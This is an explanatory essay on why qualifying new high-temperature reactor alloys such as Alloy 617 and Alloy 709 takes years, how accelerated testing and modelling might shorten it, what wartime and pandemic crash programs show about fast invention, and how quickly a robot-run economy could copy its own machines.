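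Self-driving laboratories could help here too, since software can vary the temperature and ingredients in hundreds of small batches and identify which differences matter. But someone still has to build and run the full-size furnace before engineers know how evenly it heats. If a change in the furnace alters the material, earlier tests of how long it lasts may no longer apply, so engineers usually need to settle the production method before they can finish approving the material for long service.

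## Why does it take years to qualify a new material, and can the time be cut?

A company that can make a new material consistently still has to show that the material will last. For many products this is quick, and a maker of phone cases can drop a few hundred of them on concrete and start selling. Qualification takes much longer when a part must work safely for decades in conditions that damage it slowly. Hot metal parts in nuclear reactors are among the slowest to qualify.

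### Alloy 617

Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, can work at 950 °C, about 200 degrees above the limit for any metal that designers of high-temperature reactors could previously use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers added it to the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code in the fall of 2019. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New Alloy Material Approved for Use in High-Temperature Nuclear Plants* (2020) describes it as only the sixth material cleared for such reactors. The department spent 12 years and $15 million getting it approved, and earlier work on the alloy went back decades.

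The main physical reason for the delay was creep, the gradual stretching of a material under a steady load. Atoms in a hot metal shift position often enough that the metal deforms under loads it could carry indefinitely when cold. Creep starts to matter at about half the melting point, measured from absolute zero, which is about 590 °C for a steel that melts at 1,450 °C.

To measure creep, engineers put a fixed load on a heated metal bar and record how much it stretches. The bar usually stretches quickly at first, then settles into a slow, steady rate. Later, tiny cavities grow and join up inside the metal, and the stretching speeds up until the bar breaks. ASME bases its long-term stress limits on how long the metal takes to stretch by 1 percent, to enter this final stage, and to break, according to *Code Qualification of Alloy 709 for High Temperature Reactor Structural Applications* (Sham,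 2022).

The researchers had to test several batches of Alloy 617 because small differences in composition and manufacture can change how a metal behaves. A laboratory with enough machines can test every batch at once.

ASME also limits how far engineers can extrapolate from their tests. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *INL-led team completes 12-year quest to add alloy to ASME toolkit* (2020) describes a limit of three times the test duration, so qualifying a metal for 100,000 hours of service (11.4 years) requires about 33,000 hours of data (3.75 years). Since power plants run for decades, 100,000 hours is about the shortest life worth approving.

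Sham gives a higher limit of five for stable metals such as stainless steels and nickel alloys, as long as engineers can use the metal's internal structure to justify anything above three. The limit stays at three for ferritic-martensitic steels, whose structure slowly changes during use.

| Design life | Minimum test time, stable alloys | Minimum test time, ferritic-martensitic steels |
|---|---|---|
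| 100,000 hours (11.4 years) | 2.3 years | 3.8 years |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 6.8 years | 11.4 years |
| 500,000 hours (57 years) | 11.4 years | 19 years |

Once they had their data, the Alloy 617 researchers proposed cautious design figures to ASME's committees. The members are volunteers from industry, national laboratories and elsewhere, and they meet four times a year to consider changes to the code. The researchers had to win agreement from a working group, then a subgroup and finally the full committee. Balloting took three years. Richard Wright, who managed the project, told the Consortium that reviving a process nobody had used for so long was a big challenge in itself.

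### How much of the delay was physical?

Under the threefold limit, the longest creep tests needed at least 3.75 years, and balloting took another three. Together these account for a little over half of the 12 years. The other five years or so had to cover everything else, from obtaining the metal to analyzing the results and writing the proposal.

AI could shorten much of this. It could draft the proposal as the data came in and answer the committees' questions within minutes, and the committees could meet weekly instead of every three months. But the members would have to agree to work that way, and they might reasonably want time to look for mistakes in a rule that protects the public.

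Institutional delay can also continue after ASME has voted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not propose adding the 2023 edition of ASME's code to its regulations until February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). No physical process requires a wait of more than two years between publishing a code and adopting it.

If everything except the longest creep test became instant, the 12 years would shrink to 3.75, making the process 3.2 times as fast. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 4,000-fold in 12 years and 13-fold in 3.75. Removing the institutional delay would therefore help a lot, but a new alloy would still arrive late for an economy growing that fast.

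### Alloy 709 and approval in stages

Researchers at the same national laboratories are trying to get a stainless steel called Alloy 709 into use sooner by qualifying it in stages. It is meant mainly for reactors cooled by liquid sodium. The steel is hardly new. British reactors have used an early relative to encase their fuel since 1962, and Japanese power plants used about 500 metric tons of a closely related steel between 1995 and 2005.

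Even so, the Department of Energy spent eight years comparing candidates and testing the best ones before it started qualifying Alloy 709 in 2016. ASME requires data from at least three commercial batches, so steelmakers had to scale up from a 500-pound laboratory batch to batches of around 40,000 pounds. The first large batch arrived in the 2017 fiscal year and the third in 2022.

The researchers plan to ask ASME to approve the steel for 100,000 hours first, then for 300,000 and 500,000 hours as longer tests finish. *Summary of FY 2024 A709 Code Case Testing at ANL, INL and ORNL* (Wang and Fan, 2024) lists the creep data behind each stage, and Sham estimates when it would be ready if money and equipment were no constraint.

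| Approved life | Length of supporting creep tests | Data ready, from start of long tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | about 24,000 hours | 4 years |
| 300,000 hours | 25,000–68,000 hours | 7 years |
| 500,000 hours | 91,000–109,000 hours | 12 years |

In each row, the approved life is four to five times the longest test, so the plan relies on the more generous limit for stable alloys.

Approving a material in stages removes much of the wait without making any test faster. Suppose a reactor could open as soon as the first set of data was ready, four years into testing. The data for 300,000 hours would arrive when the reactor was three years old, and the data for 500,000 hours when it was eight. Both would arrive before the reactor's first approval ran out at 11.4 years. If the later results were bad, though, the owner would have to run the reactor at a lower temperature or close it early.

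The program has moved much more slowly than that. Researchers finished collecting data for the first stage at the end of 2024, according to Wang, Fan and colleagues in *Draft Fatigue Design Curves and Creep-Fatigue Interaction Diagram*. The draft was due to go to ASME in 2026, according to Jokisaari, Massey and colleagues in *Environmental Degradation Testing of Alloy 709*. Ten years after qualification began, Alloy 709 was only reaching the stage at which Alloy 617 had still needed three more years.

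Creep testing accounts for less than a third of those ten years, since a 24,000-hour test takes 2.7 years. The researchers spent much of the rest waiting for metal, because the third commercial batch came five years after the first. If steelmakers had supplied all three batches at once, the researchers might have finished the first stage three or four years sooner. Robot-run steelworks could plausibly supply them together, so even some of the physical delay comes from scarce equipment rather than from the steel's properties.

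Regulators will also want to know how the steel behaves inside a particular kind of reactor. Jokisaari and colleagues describe tests in flowing sodium for up to 20,000 hours, which found no unusual corrosion. Neutrons had a clearer effect, since after irradiation at 600 °C the steel could stretch by only about 20 percent before breaking, down from about 40 percent. Laboratories can run such tests alongside the creep tests, so the extra tests need not add to the total time if they start early.

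### Testing many units at once

Some qualification tests get shorter when a company can afford more samples. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an electronic part fails no more than once in a million hours. If the failure rate *r* is constant, the probability of no failures in *H* unit-hours (one unit-hour is one part running for one hour) is e^(−*rH*).

The manufacturer wants to be confident, at some level *C*, that the true rate is no higher than *r*. It therefore runs the test for long enough that parts with a rate of *r* would get through without a failure only 1 − *C* of the time. Setting e^(−*rH*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

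*H* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the manufacturer needs about 3 million unit-hours without a failure. It can run 3,000 parts for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), or 30,000 parts for four days. An industrial explosion would make this kind of test much faster.

This method doesn't work for parts that wear out, because their failure rate rises with age. Engineers often describe wear with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of parts that have failed by time *t* is

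1 − e^(−(*t*/*L*)^*m*)

Here *L* is the age by which 63 percent have failed, and a larger *m* means that failures cluster more closely around that age. If a gearbox design has *L* = 20,000 hours (2.3 years) and *m* = 4, only about six in a million gearboxes would fail in the first 1,000 hours. A six-week test of 3,000 gearboxes would then have a 98 percent chance of ending with no failures. The company would conclude that at most 2 percent would fail within 20,000 hours, when the real figure is 63 percent.

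Testing a million gearboxes for six weeks would reveal a few early failures, but engineers would still have to guess how fast the failure rate rises after that. To measure two years of wear, they have to run some gearboxes for two years or find a way to make them wear faster.

### Testing under harsher conditions

An accelerated test does the latter. In some cases engineers only need to repeat a load more often. Wang and Fan describe tests of metal fatigue, the damage that builds up when a load comes and goes. At the standard speed, a million small cycles would take about two months. For the smallest loads, where the steel springs back almost perfectly, the researchers ran 2.5 cycles a second, finishing a million in less than five days. The faster cycling had a side effect at 816 °C. In the three longest tests, the steel deformed more with each cycle as the test went on, so the researchers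 may have to adjust those results.

Heat is a more common way to speed up damage. Many chemical reactions go faster by a predictable amount as the temperature rises, and engineers calculate the speed-up with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration factor = e^[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*E* is the activation energy, the barrier that atoms or molecules must cross for the damage to happen. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. *T*₁ is the service temperature and *T*₂ is the test temperature, both in kelvins.

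Suppose an electronic part normally runs at 55 °C, and the damage that limits its life has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. At 125 °C the damage builds up about 78 times faster, so 47 days in an oven can simulate ten years of use. That test would be well worth the wait even in an economy that doubled every year.

But the result depends heavily on *E*. If *E* is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22, and simulating ten years of use would take more than five months in the oven. At 1.0 electronvolts, the factor is about 500, and a week would be enough. Engineers can measure *E* by running the part at several high temperatures and comparing how soon it fails, but this gives the right answer only if the same kind of damage limits the part's life at every temperature, including its normal operating temperature.

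Heat sometimes causes failures that wouldn't happen in normal use. A plastic seal that stays solid at 55 °C may soften at 125 °C, so a good part fails. Passing a bad part is more dangerous. Suppose slow corrosion with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts will eventually destroy the part. The oven speeds up this corrosion only 6.5 times, so the 47-day test covers about ten months of it. The part passes, and customers discover the problem years later. The oven may also drive off the moisture that the corrosion needs, in which case the test won't show it at all.

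Engineers face the same difficulty with creep. To compare creep tests at different temperatures, they often use the Larson–Miller parameter:

*P* = *T* × (*C* + log₁₀ *t*)

*T* is the temperature in kelvins, *t* is the time to rupture in hours, and *C* is a constant, often about 20. Under a given load, a metal should break at the same value of *P* whatever the temperature, so a short test at high temperature can stand in for a long one at a lower temperature. Wang and Fan's longest finished test of Alloy 709 took 33,835 hours, or almost four years, at 700 °C. With *C* at 20, the formula predicts that the same load would break the steel in about three months at 750 °C.

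The formula has worked well for Alloy 709 so far. *FY25 Status Update on A709 Code Case Testing at ANL* reports that the formula describes the creep of all three commercial batches, based on 52 completed tests at Argonne National Laboratory. But a formula fitted to short tests cannot account for damage that appears only later, which is why extrapolation is limited.

Alloy 709 shows how tests at high temperatures can mislead. The steel gets much of its resistance to creep from tiny particles that form inside it while it is hot. Sham explains that below about 525 °C these particles may form too slowly, and harmful ones may form instead. A test at 700 °C could therefore make the steel look better than it would be in a cooler part of the reactor. The researchers used computer simulations to design a remedy, which is to bake the steel at 775 °C for ten hours before use. The simulations saved a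 lot of time, but the researchers still had to examine the treated steel to confirm that it had the structure they wanted, which it did.

In August 2026, the American defense research agency DARPA began looking for a better accelerated test for reinforced concrete through a program called Resilient. DARPA (2026) says that engineers have to choose between quick laboratory tests that imitate real damage poorly and slow observation of real structures, partly because loads, chemicals and temperature changes worsen each other's effects. According to DARPA's list of answers for applicants, researchers must both predict when a structure will fail and reproduce how it fails. Applications closed in October, so the program has no results yet.

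### Can models replace the long tests?

A better model might let engineers extrapolate further than ASME now allows. Most current methods fit a curve to test results and extend it. Mark Messner of Argonne National Laboratory prefers to simulate the process that breaks the metal. In *Rapid Qualification of New Materials Using Modeling and Simulation* (2020), he modeled the grains of a steel called Grade 91 and the cavities that open and grow at the boundaries between them. After fitting the model to other researchers' measurements of the steel's creep under four fairly heavy loads, he could simulate lighter loads that it would carry for more than 100,000 hours, longer than almost anyone can wait for a test.

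The simulation has an advantage over a curve fitted to early results because it is based on the physics of atoms moving through a crystal, which is the same in the first month and the thirtieth year. But it includes only the kinds of damage that its makers knew to put in.

Argonne National Laboratory has developed software that fits models of this kind automatically. In a case study, such models extrapolated creep data by a factor of 20 or more. Argonne suggests that one or two years of tests might then be enough to qualify a material for 30 years of use. The models need many short tests in place of long ones. Argonne has demonstrated a robot arm that loads a sample into a testing machine and clears away the broken pieces after the test. The software could also choose the next test by calculating which result would reduce the uncertainty most, much as a self-driving laboratory chooses its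 next recipe.

*Accelerating the Qualification of New Structural Materials for High Temperature Nuclear Reactors* (Messner, 2026) makes a more recent and smaller claim. It describes case studies that cut the length of tests by a factor of four, and suggests that the number of tests could fall tenfold or more. If the original tests were just long enough to meet ASME's threefold limit on extrapolation, tests a quarter as long would mean extrapolating by a factor of 12.

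The table compares these methods for a part with a design life of 30 years.

| Method | Length of tests | Growth meanwhile, if the economy doubles every year | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold extrapolation | 10 years | about 1,000-fold | ASME's basic limit |
| Fivefold extrapolation | 6 years | 64-fold | ASME's limit for stable alloys |
| Tests four times shorter than the threefold limit requires | 2.5 years | nearly 6-fold | Messner's case studies |
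| Twentyfold extrapolation | 1.5 years | nearly 3-fold | Argonne's case study |

Going from threefold to twentyfold would save eight and a half years, far more than AI could save by speeding up the committees. It would also cut the wait to nearly the 16 months that the endurance test took in the gearbox example. Owners who expected to replace their equipment sooner, as they might in a fast-growing economy, could rely on even shorter tests.

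Case studies can show a model works on a particular metal, but ASME has not adopted a twentyfold limit. In 2026 Argonne submitted a first draft of rules that would let reactor builders use 3D-printed metal in hot parts. According to 3D Printing Industry, the laboratory next wants to shorten qualification by using machine learning to extend ASME's existing methods rather than replace them.

#### SURGE

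DARPA has set a more dramatic target for printed metal parts. A metal printer melts powder layer by layer, and each part comes out with its own microscopic defects. Manufacturers currently spend months or years adjusting a machine and testing its metal until they can rely on the results, which can easily cost more than a million dollars. DARPA's *SURGE* program would instead predict the life of each part from sensor measurements made during printing.

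The goal is to cut the evaluation from 18 months to three days and run it on an ordinary laptop, 3D Printing Industry reported when Texas A&M University and its partners won a four-year, $10.3 million grant. DARPA was awarding contracts by early 2025, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *HRL Labs joins SwRI in military additive manufacturing job* (2025), but it still qualifies the benefits with the words "if successful."

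Even complete success would solve a different problem from Alloy 617's. Engineers who know how a metal fails can look for the defects that will make one part fail sooner than another, but they can't use the same measurements to find out how an unfamiliar alloy will creep after 20 years. The U.S. Department of Energy has a broader goal of using AI to bring new materials to market within a few months to a few years of their discovery, instead of years or decades. It has not yet done this for a metal used for years at high temperatures.

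### Using a material before the tests finish

Messner's 2020 presentation proposes a way to save time even if the models are uncertain. Engineers would start long tests on many candidate materials at once and stop testing those that did badly. Meanwhile, they would use short tests and simulations to estimate a range for the long-term strength, and design the first products around the low end of that range. As results from the long tests came in, they would update the estimate and, if necessary, change how hard they ran the equipment.

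This would go further than the staged approval of Alloy 709, because products could enter service based on a prediction. Testing could continue after their first use, as long as it stayed ahead of the oldest product in service.

To see whether this could work, Messner treated a familiar stainless steel, 316H, as if it were new. Researchers already had test results for it up to about 200,000 hours, so Messner could add the data gradually and see how the estimates of its strength changed. The estimated average and the cautious lower limit both fell as longer results were added. A designer who had trusted the first estimates would have had to reduce the load later. But the average never fell below the original lower limit, so the original safety margin was enough to cover the fall in the average.

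Engineers already accept some uncertainty about a material and allow for it with a safety margin. For fatigue, Wang and Fan start from the average result and either halve the permitted strain or divide the number of cycles by 20, whichever is more cautious. Some questions also remain unanswered after approval. Idaho National Laboratory's *Alloy qualification* describes further creep tests on notched samples of Alloy 617, which show how the metal behaves where stress concentrates around a corner or groove.

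A margin limits the load a part may carry, so the part has to be thicker or run cooler. A new alloy with a large margin may therefore be no better than an old one with a small margin, in which case there is little reason to use it early. Mistakes can also be expensive to reverse, as they were with some new wartime production methods. If an economy builds a million furnaces from an alloy in its first two years, and the alloy turns out to crack in its third year, the owners have to replace them all at about the same time. Messner asks whether designers, regulators and the bodies that write the codes could work with figures that may change. They probably could for a warehouse robot, since a broken gearbox does little harm, but a reactor vessel is a much harder case.

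### Why new kinds of material are harder

The 316H test was possible only because people had already spent decades studying the steel. Most evidence that a model can extrapolate twentyfold also depends on decades of earlier study. Researchers withhold the later results, use the model to predict them, and compare the predictions with the results. A new material has no later results, so engineers have to assume that a model that worked on older materials will also work on the new one.

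That is a reasonable assumption for a slightly different stainless steel. Researchers know which particles form in such steels, how fast atoms move through them and where the cavities appear, so a few new measurements may be enough to adjust an existing model. But a new class of material might fail by a process nobody has seen. If that process takes five years to become visible, a million one-month tests may show no sign of it.

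Even a familiar composition can lose some of this advantage when the metal is printed. Printing changes the metal's internal structure, and the properties of printed metal vary more than those of ordinary rolled metal, sometimes within a single part. According to Messner, engineers in 2020 had very little long-term data on how printed metal behaved at high temperatures. Ten years of data would still take ten years to collect, even though robots could now run thousands of short tests in a few weeks.

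AI would therefore save the most time on materials that resemble those already in use. A slightly stronger steel might be qualified in a year or two, given a good model and a cooperative committee. An entirely new kind of heat-resistant material would require a large safety margin, a short approved life or a long wait. The first material of that kind would also take the longest to qualify, because its long tests would supply the data for modeling the next.

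## Have new designs ever been invented and mass-produced at speed?

Qualifying a new material can take a decade, but some inventions have gone from idea to mass production much faster, mostly in emergencies. Three wartime examples and one from the COVID-19 pandemic show that frontier invention isn't always slow, and their dates show which stages took the most time.

| Case | Idea | First prototype | First use | Volume production | Longest stage |
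|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | March 1941 | December 1942 | July 1945 | Early 1945 | Designing and building the plant, 22 months |
| B-29 bomber | Early 1940 | September 1942 | June 1944 | Spring 1944 | Making the engine reliable, over 7 years |
| Welded Liberty ship | Early 1941 | None; first ship finished December 1941 | Early 1942 | 1942 | Explaining why hulls cracked, over 3 years |
| Moderna vaccine | January 2020 | February 2020 | December 2020 | Early 2021 | Human trials and review, 9 months |

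The "idea" column shows when work on each product began. All four also drew on older research, so their full histories are longer.

### Plutonium

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so engineers make it in nuclear reactors, where uranium atoms split and release neutrons that turn other uranium atoms into plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on December 2, 1942. It was a stack of graphite and uranium that produced half a watt. The B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, which was designed for 250 million watts, started up less than 22 months later.

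According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the day before Fermi's Chicago pile first worked. Engineers were still comparing helium, water, heavy water and liquid bismuth as coolants. DuPont favored helium until Fermi's measurements showed that a reactor would have more neutrons to spare than expected, which made water practical. Construction at Hanford began in June 1943, months before a pilot reactor in Tennessee first ran. The pilot was air-cooled, so it tested only part of the Hanford design.

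The B Reactor started on September 26, 1944. Two days later its power fell and it shut down. A reactor keeps running only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split atom splits another, and this reactor had very few neutrons to spare. Physicists traced the shutdown to xenon-135, which forms a few hours after uranium splits and absorbs neutrons extremely well. Once the reactor stopped, half of the xenon decayed every nine hours, so the reactor could restart, but then more xenon built up.

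The remedy was more uranium. The physicists had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 tubes of fuel, but DuPont had built it with 2,004. Bankoff (2004), who took part, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the power held steady once about 1,950 tubes were full. Bankoff credits the extra tubes to the head of DuPont's design team, who added a third to the minimum because chemical engineers normally did.

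Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, remembered more of an argument over the extra tubes. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, he says he and the physicist John Wheeler pressed for them because small design changes kept using up spare neutrons. Drilling the extra holes delayed the shielding by about a week. Babcock thought that without the extra tubes the reactor would at first have made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250. At about 6 kilograms per bomb, making enough for one would have taken 60 days instead of 24.

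Wheeler had considered a poison like xenon, but he calculated that it would matter only if it absorbed neutrons about three times as strongly as any known substance, which seemed very unlikely. Xenon-135 turned out to absorb them about 70 times as strongly. Wheeler and Babcock visited the pilot reactor to look for signs of such a poison, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments for this, and Babcock did not insist because he did not want to make enemies. A more persistent team might have found the xenon early, though Bankoff says the effect was not observable at the lower power of earlier reactors.

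### The B-29

The US Army asked for designs for a very long-range bomber in early 1940. It ordered more than 1,500 B-29s before the first one flew in September 1942, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29’s Battle of Kansas* (2012). Boeing broke ground on its bomber plant in Wichita 15 months before that flight and finished the first production planes in July 1943. If it had waited for the flight before starting the plant, those planes might not have appeared until about October 1944.

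But the engine wasn't ready. The Wright R-3350 had first run in 1937, but its maker concentrated on engines that were already selling. According to HistoryNet, the company also moved engineers to a 42-cylinder engine that never went into service. The R-3350 therefore missed much of its normal testing. It overheated and caught fire, and its magnesium parts fed the flames. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second B-29 prototype in Seattle, killing everyone aboard and 20 people on the ground.

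By January 1944 the factories had built 97 B-29s, but only 16 were serviceable, according to the Air Force historian Ortensie in *FLASHBACK*. Mechanics in Kansas spent the rest of the winter repairing and modifying the planes, often outdoors, and had 150 ready by mid-April. The B-29 flew its first combat mission in June.

The B-29's engines were still failing, and investigators blamed them for 14 of the 29 crashes up to May 1944. Some valves contained faulty metal, which the manufacturers then corrected. In the end, engine trouble brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army got the bomber perhaps a year earlier by ordering it before the tests were complete, but its crews discovered faults that engineers could have found on a test stand.

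The engine's seven years of development are a poor measure of how fast an engine can be developed, because hardly anyone was trying to hurry in the first few years.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo vessel based on a British design, with a type of steam engine that was already old, so its design was closer to catch-up than to invention. But American yards built it in a new way, welding large prefabricated sections together instead of riveting the hull plate by plate. They finished the first ship in December 1941, delivered more than 500 in 1942, and had built about 2,700 by the end of the war.

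The wartime shipbuilding program skipped the prototype stage, and some of the hulls cracked. The first of its welded ships to break in two was the tanker *Schenectady*, in January 1943, when it was about two weeks old and lying in still water. According to the welding research organization TWI, another tanker broke in two in March at the entrance to New York harbor, and in April the government set up a board to investigate.

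The board blamed notches and the steel. Some steels bend when warm but snap when cold, especially where a sharp corner or a bad weld concentrates the stress. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but the steel in a welded hull is continuous, so a crack that starts at the corner of a hatch can run around the ship. Yards began rounding the corners and riveting on straps to stop cracks before the failures were fully explained. The board signed its final report in July 1946, and metallurgists were still studying steel from broken ships in 1949.

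Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* quotes the board's figures. Of 4,694 merchant ships, 25 suffered a complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom, eight of them were lost at sea, and 26 people died. The article defends a shipbuilder, but on these numbers it has a good case. About one ship in 190 fractured completely, when the Allies urgently needed to replace ships sunk by submarines. The danger continued after the war, however, and in 1952 two wartime tankers split in half off Cape Cod within hours of each other.

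### Moderna's vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. The vaccine contains messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. Moderna finished the first batch for human trials on February 7, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16. US regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18.

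The vaccine took 340 days to go from design to authorization, including 277 days for human trials and review. The design was quick because researchers had already done the hard part. In 2005 they learned how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked less inflammation, and by 2017 they had worked out how to hold a related virus's spike protein in the right shape.

The last and largest trial began on July 27 with a plan to stop after 151 volunteers had fallen ill with COVID-19. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. What determines the precision of such a trial is mainly the number of infections, so its length depends on how fast they occur:

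infections per month = (*N*/2) × *r* × (2 − *E*)

*N* is the number of volunteers, *r* is the share of unvaccinated people infected each month, and *E* is the vaccine's efficacy, the fraction of infections it prevents. If *r* is 0.5 percent and *E* is 90 percent, a trial with 30,000 people, about the size of Moderna's, would have 83 infections a month and reach 151 in less than two months. With 3,000 people, it would take a year and a half. Larger samples shorten reliability tests of electronic parts in the same way.

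Enrolling more people can't remove every delay. Volunteers received their second dose four weeks after the first, and the trial counted only infections that began at least two weeks after that. Regulators also wanted two months of side-effect monitoring after the last dose for half of the volunteers. Even if everyone had enrolled on the first day, the trial would have lasted about three months.

The pandemic itself helped speed up the trial, because infections were surging in the United States that autumn. The number of cases among participants rose from 95 in the analysis Moderna announced on November 16 to 196 in the one it announced two weeks later. Of the 196, 185 were in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. The groups were the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94 percent.

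### What bought the speed?

In all four cases, people built before they had finished testing. The US government paid for 100 million doses of Moderna's vaccine months before anyone knew whether it worked. If building a factory and running a set of tests each take 18 months, doing them at the same time saves 18 months, but the factory is useless if the design fails. More intelligence would reduce that risk because a better designer would pick designs that fail less often, but the tests would still take 18 months.

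The bomb program also paid for several designs at once. If three independent methods each have an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 88 percent. Groves pursued three main ways of making bomb material, and scientists at Los Alamos worked on two ways of setting off plutonium. They abandoned the simpler one in July 1944, after measurements confirmed that plutonium from the pilot reactor contained an isotope that would make the bomb go off too early. Glenn Seaborg, whose team had discovered plutonium, had warned of this, but nobody could confirm it until a reactor had made plutonium to measure. AI could produce and compare more alternatives than any wartime laboratory, but the expensive part was building a plant for each.

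Spare margin is harder for the optimist to explain. Bankoff says the physicists' estimate for the B Reactor was nearly correct for a reactor without xenon. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious in adding the extra tubes. A cleverer designer with more faith in its own calculations might have left them out. DuPont's engineers only had to assume that the calculation had missed something; they did not need to know about xenon.

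Intelligence would have helped most where the programs were short of engineers and managers. At one of the Tennessee plants, designers could not produce blueprints fast enough to keep up with the builders. At Hanford, a lack of final blueprints, along with a lack of workers, halted construction of the plutonium extraction buildings in the summer of 1943. When the head of the Army Air Forces visited Kansas in March 1944, nobody could tell him where the missing B-29 parts were. AI systems could plausibly have fixed all of this. They might also have saved the ships. Engineers had known since the early 1900s how to test steel by hitting a notched bar with a pendulum, and repeating the test on cold steel takes minutes, but the standards for ship steel did not require it.

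Faster design would have helped much less with the vaccine. Even instant design would have saved only two days out of 340. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have saved months, but ethical concerns were the main obstacle to that, not a shortage of ideas.

Much of the remaining wartime speed came from heavy spending and a willingness to accept failures. The B-29 cost about $3 billion and the bomb program about $2 billion, when a Liberty ship cost $2 million. Governments also tolerated risks to crews and sailors that they would be unlikely to accept in peacetime. A richer economy could more easily afford such spending. More intelligence would not make people more willing to risk their lives on new machines, although robots could do some of the dangerous testing.

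### How much can four successes prove?

Four examples chosen because they succeeded can't show how often a crash program works. Even within the bomb program, the results varied. In late 1942 Groves approved a plant called K-25 to enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through a very fine barrier. Construction of the main building began in September 1943, when nobody could yet make a good enough barrier. Groves ordered a crash program to develop one, but the problem was still delaying the plant in the spring of 1944. By then even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it. K-25 had the same boss and wartime priority as Hanford, but it did not contribute until 1945.

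Groves covered part of the gap by copying a small plant that the Navy was building in Philadelphia. It used a different method to enrich uranium, in 100 tall columns. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a version with 2,142 columns.

The search for an HIV vaccine has gone much worse. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. The American government has since spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the search for long periods, but no vaccine has been approved. The best result from a large trial, in Thailand in 2009, was a 31 percent reduction in infections among 16,000 volunteers. A follow-up in South Africa stopped in 2020 because the vaccine wasn't working.

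Moderna has tested HIV vaccines using the same technology that let it design a COVID-19 vaccine in two days. Researchers already knew more about how to stop COVID-19, because most people's immune systems defeat the virus and earlier work had identified its spike as a good target. But almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and the virus mutates so quickly that researchers are still looking for a way to provoke the right antibodies. More intelligence may help most with problems like this, but each new idea still needs a trial in people.

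The successes mostly came after someone had shown that the basic idea worked, when what remained was a hard but fairly well-defined engineering job. A lot of industrial invention is like this, such as designing a better gearbox or a cheaper solar cell, but the description fits the search for a new class of heat-resistant material less well.

Even the fast cases would be slow compared with an industrial explosion. An economy that doubled every year would nearly double in the time it took to develop and authorize Moderna's vaccine, and would grow about 20-fold between the first request for the B-29 and its first combat mission.

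Crash programs also take resources from other work. DuPont needed aluminum tubes about 50 feet long for the B Reactor, and Bankoff recalls that only one machine in the world could make them. It was being used to make wing spars for bombers, so the government had that work stopped. AI could supply engineers to a thousand such programs at once, but programs that needed the same machine would still have to share it until somebody built more.

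## Does industrial growth have to wait for invention?

A second machine for making aluminum tubes would have ended Hanford's shortage, and it could have been a copy of the first. Much of industry can expand by copying existing machines. How fast a whole economy could grow this way depends on how quickly its machines can make everything needed to build more machines.

### How fast can machines copy themselves?

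Governments already collect most of the figures needed to estimate this. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminum. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and assumed that robots and AI did all the work but production methods stayed the same.

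An imaginary economy with only two industries, metal and machines, shows how the calculation works:

- To produce $1 of metal a year, the metal industry uses up $0.20 of metal and needs $1.50 worth of machines.
- To produce $1 of machines a year, the machine industry uses up $0.40 of metal and needs $0.50 worth of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of metal, $40 for the machines and $10 for making the metal itself. The metal industry needs $75 worth of machines and the machine industry needs $50 worth, for a total stock of $125. Each year, $12.50 of the new machines replace worn-out ones and the other $87.50 add to the stock, which therefore grows at a rate of 70 percent a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are made, this growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about one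 year.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical essays, Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists what every industry produces in a year. *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the extra equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* at which the two sides can balance. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

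Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry to replace workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so these costs slow growth only slightly. The table shows how the doubling time rises as each row adds costs to those in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Present working hours | Around the clock, with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
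|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. The bottom row depends on how much people would choose to consume, which is hard to guess. Binder calculates that if they reinvested half of all output, the economy would double every 20 months.

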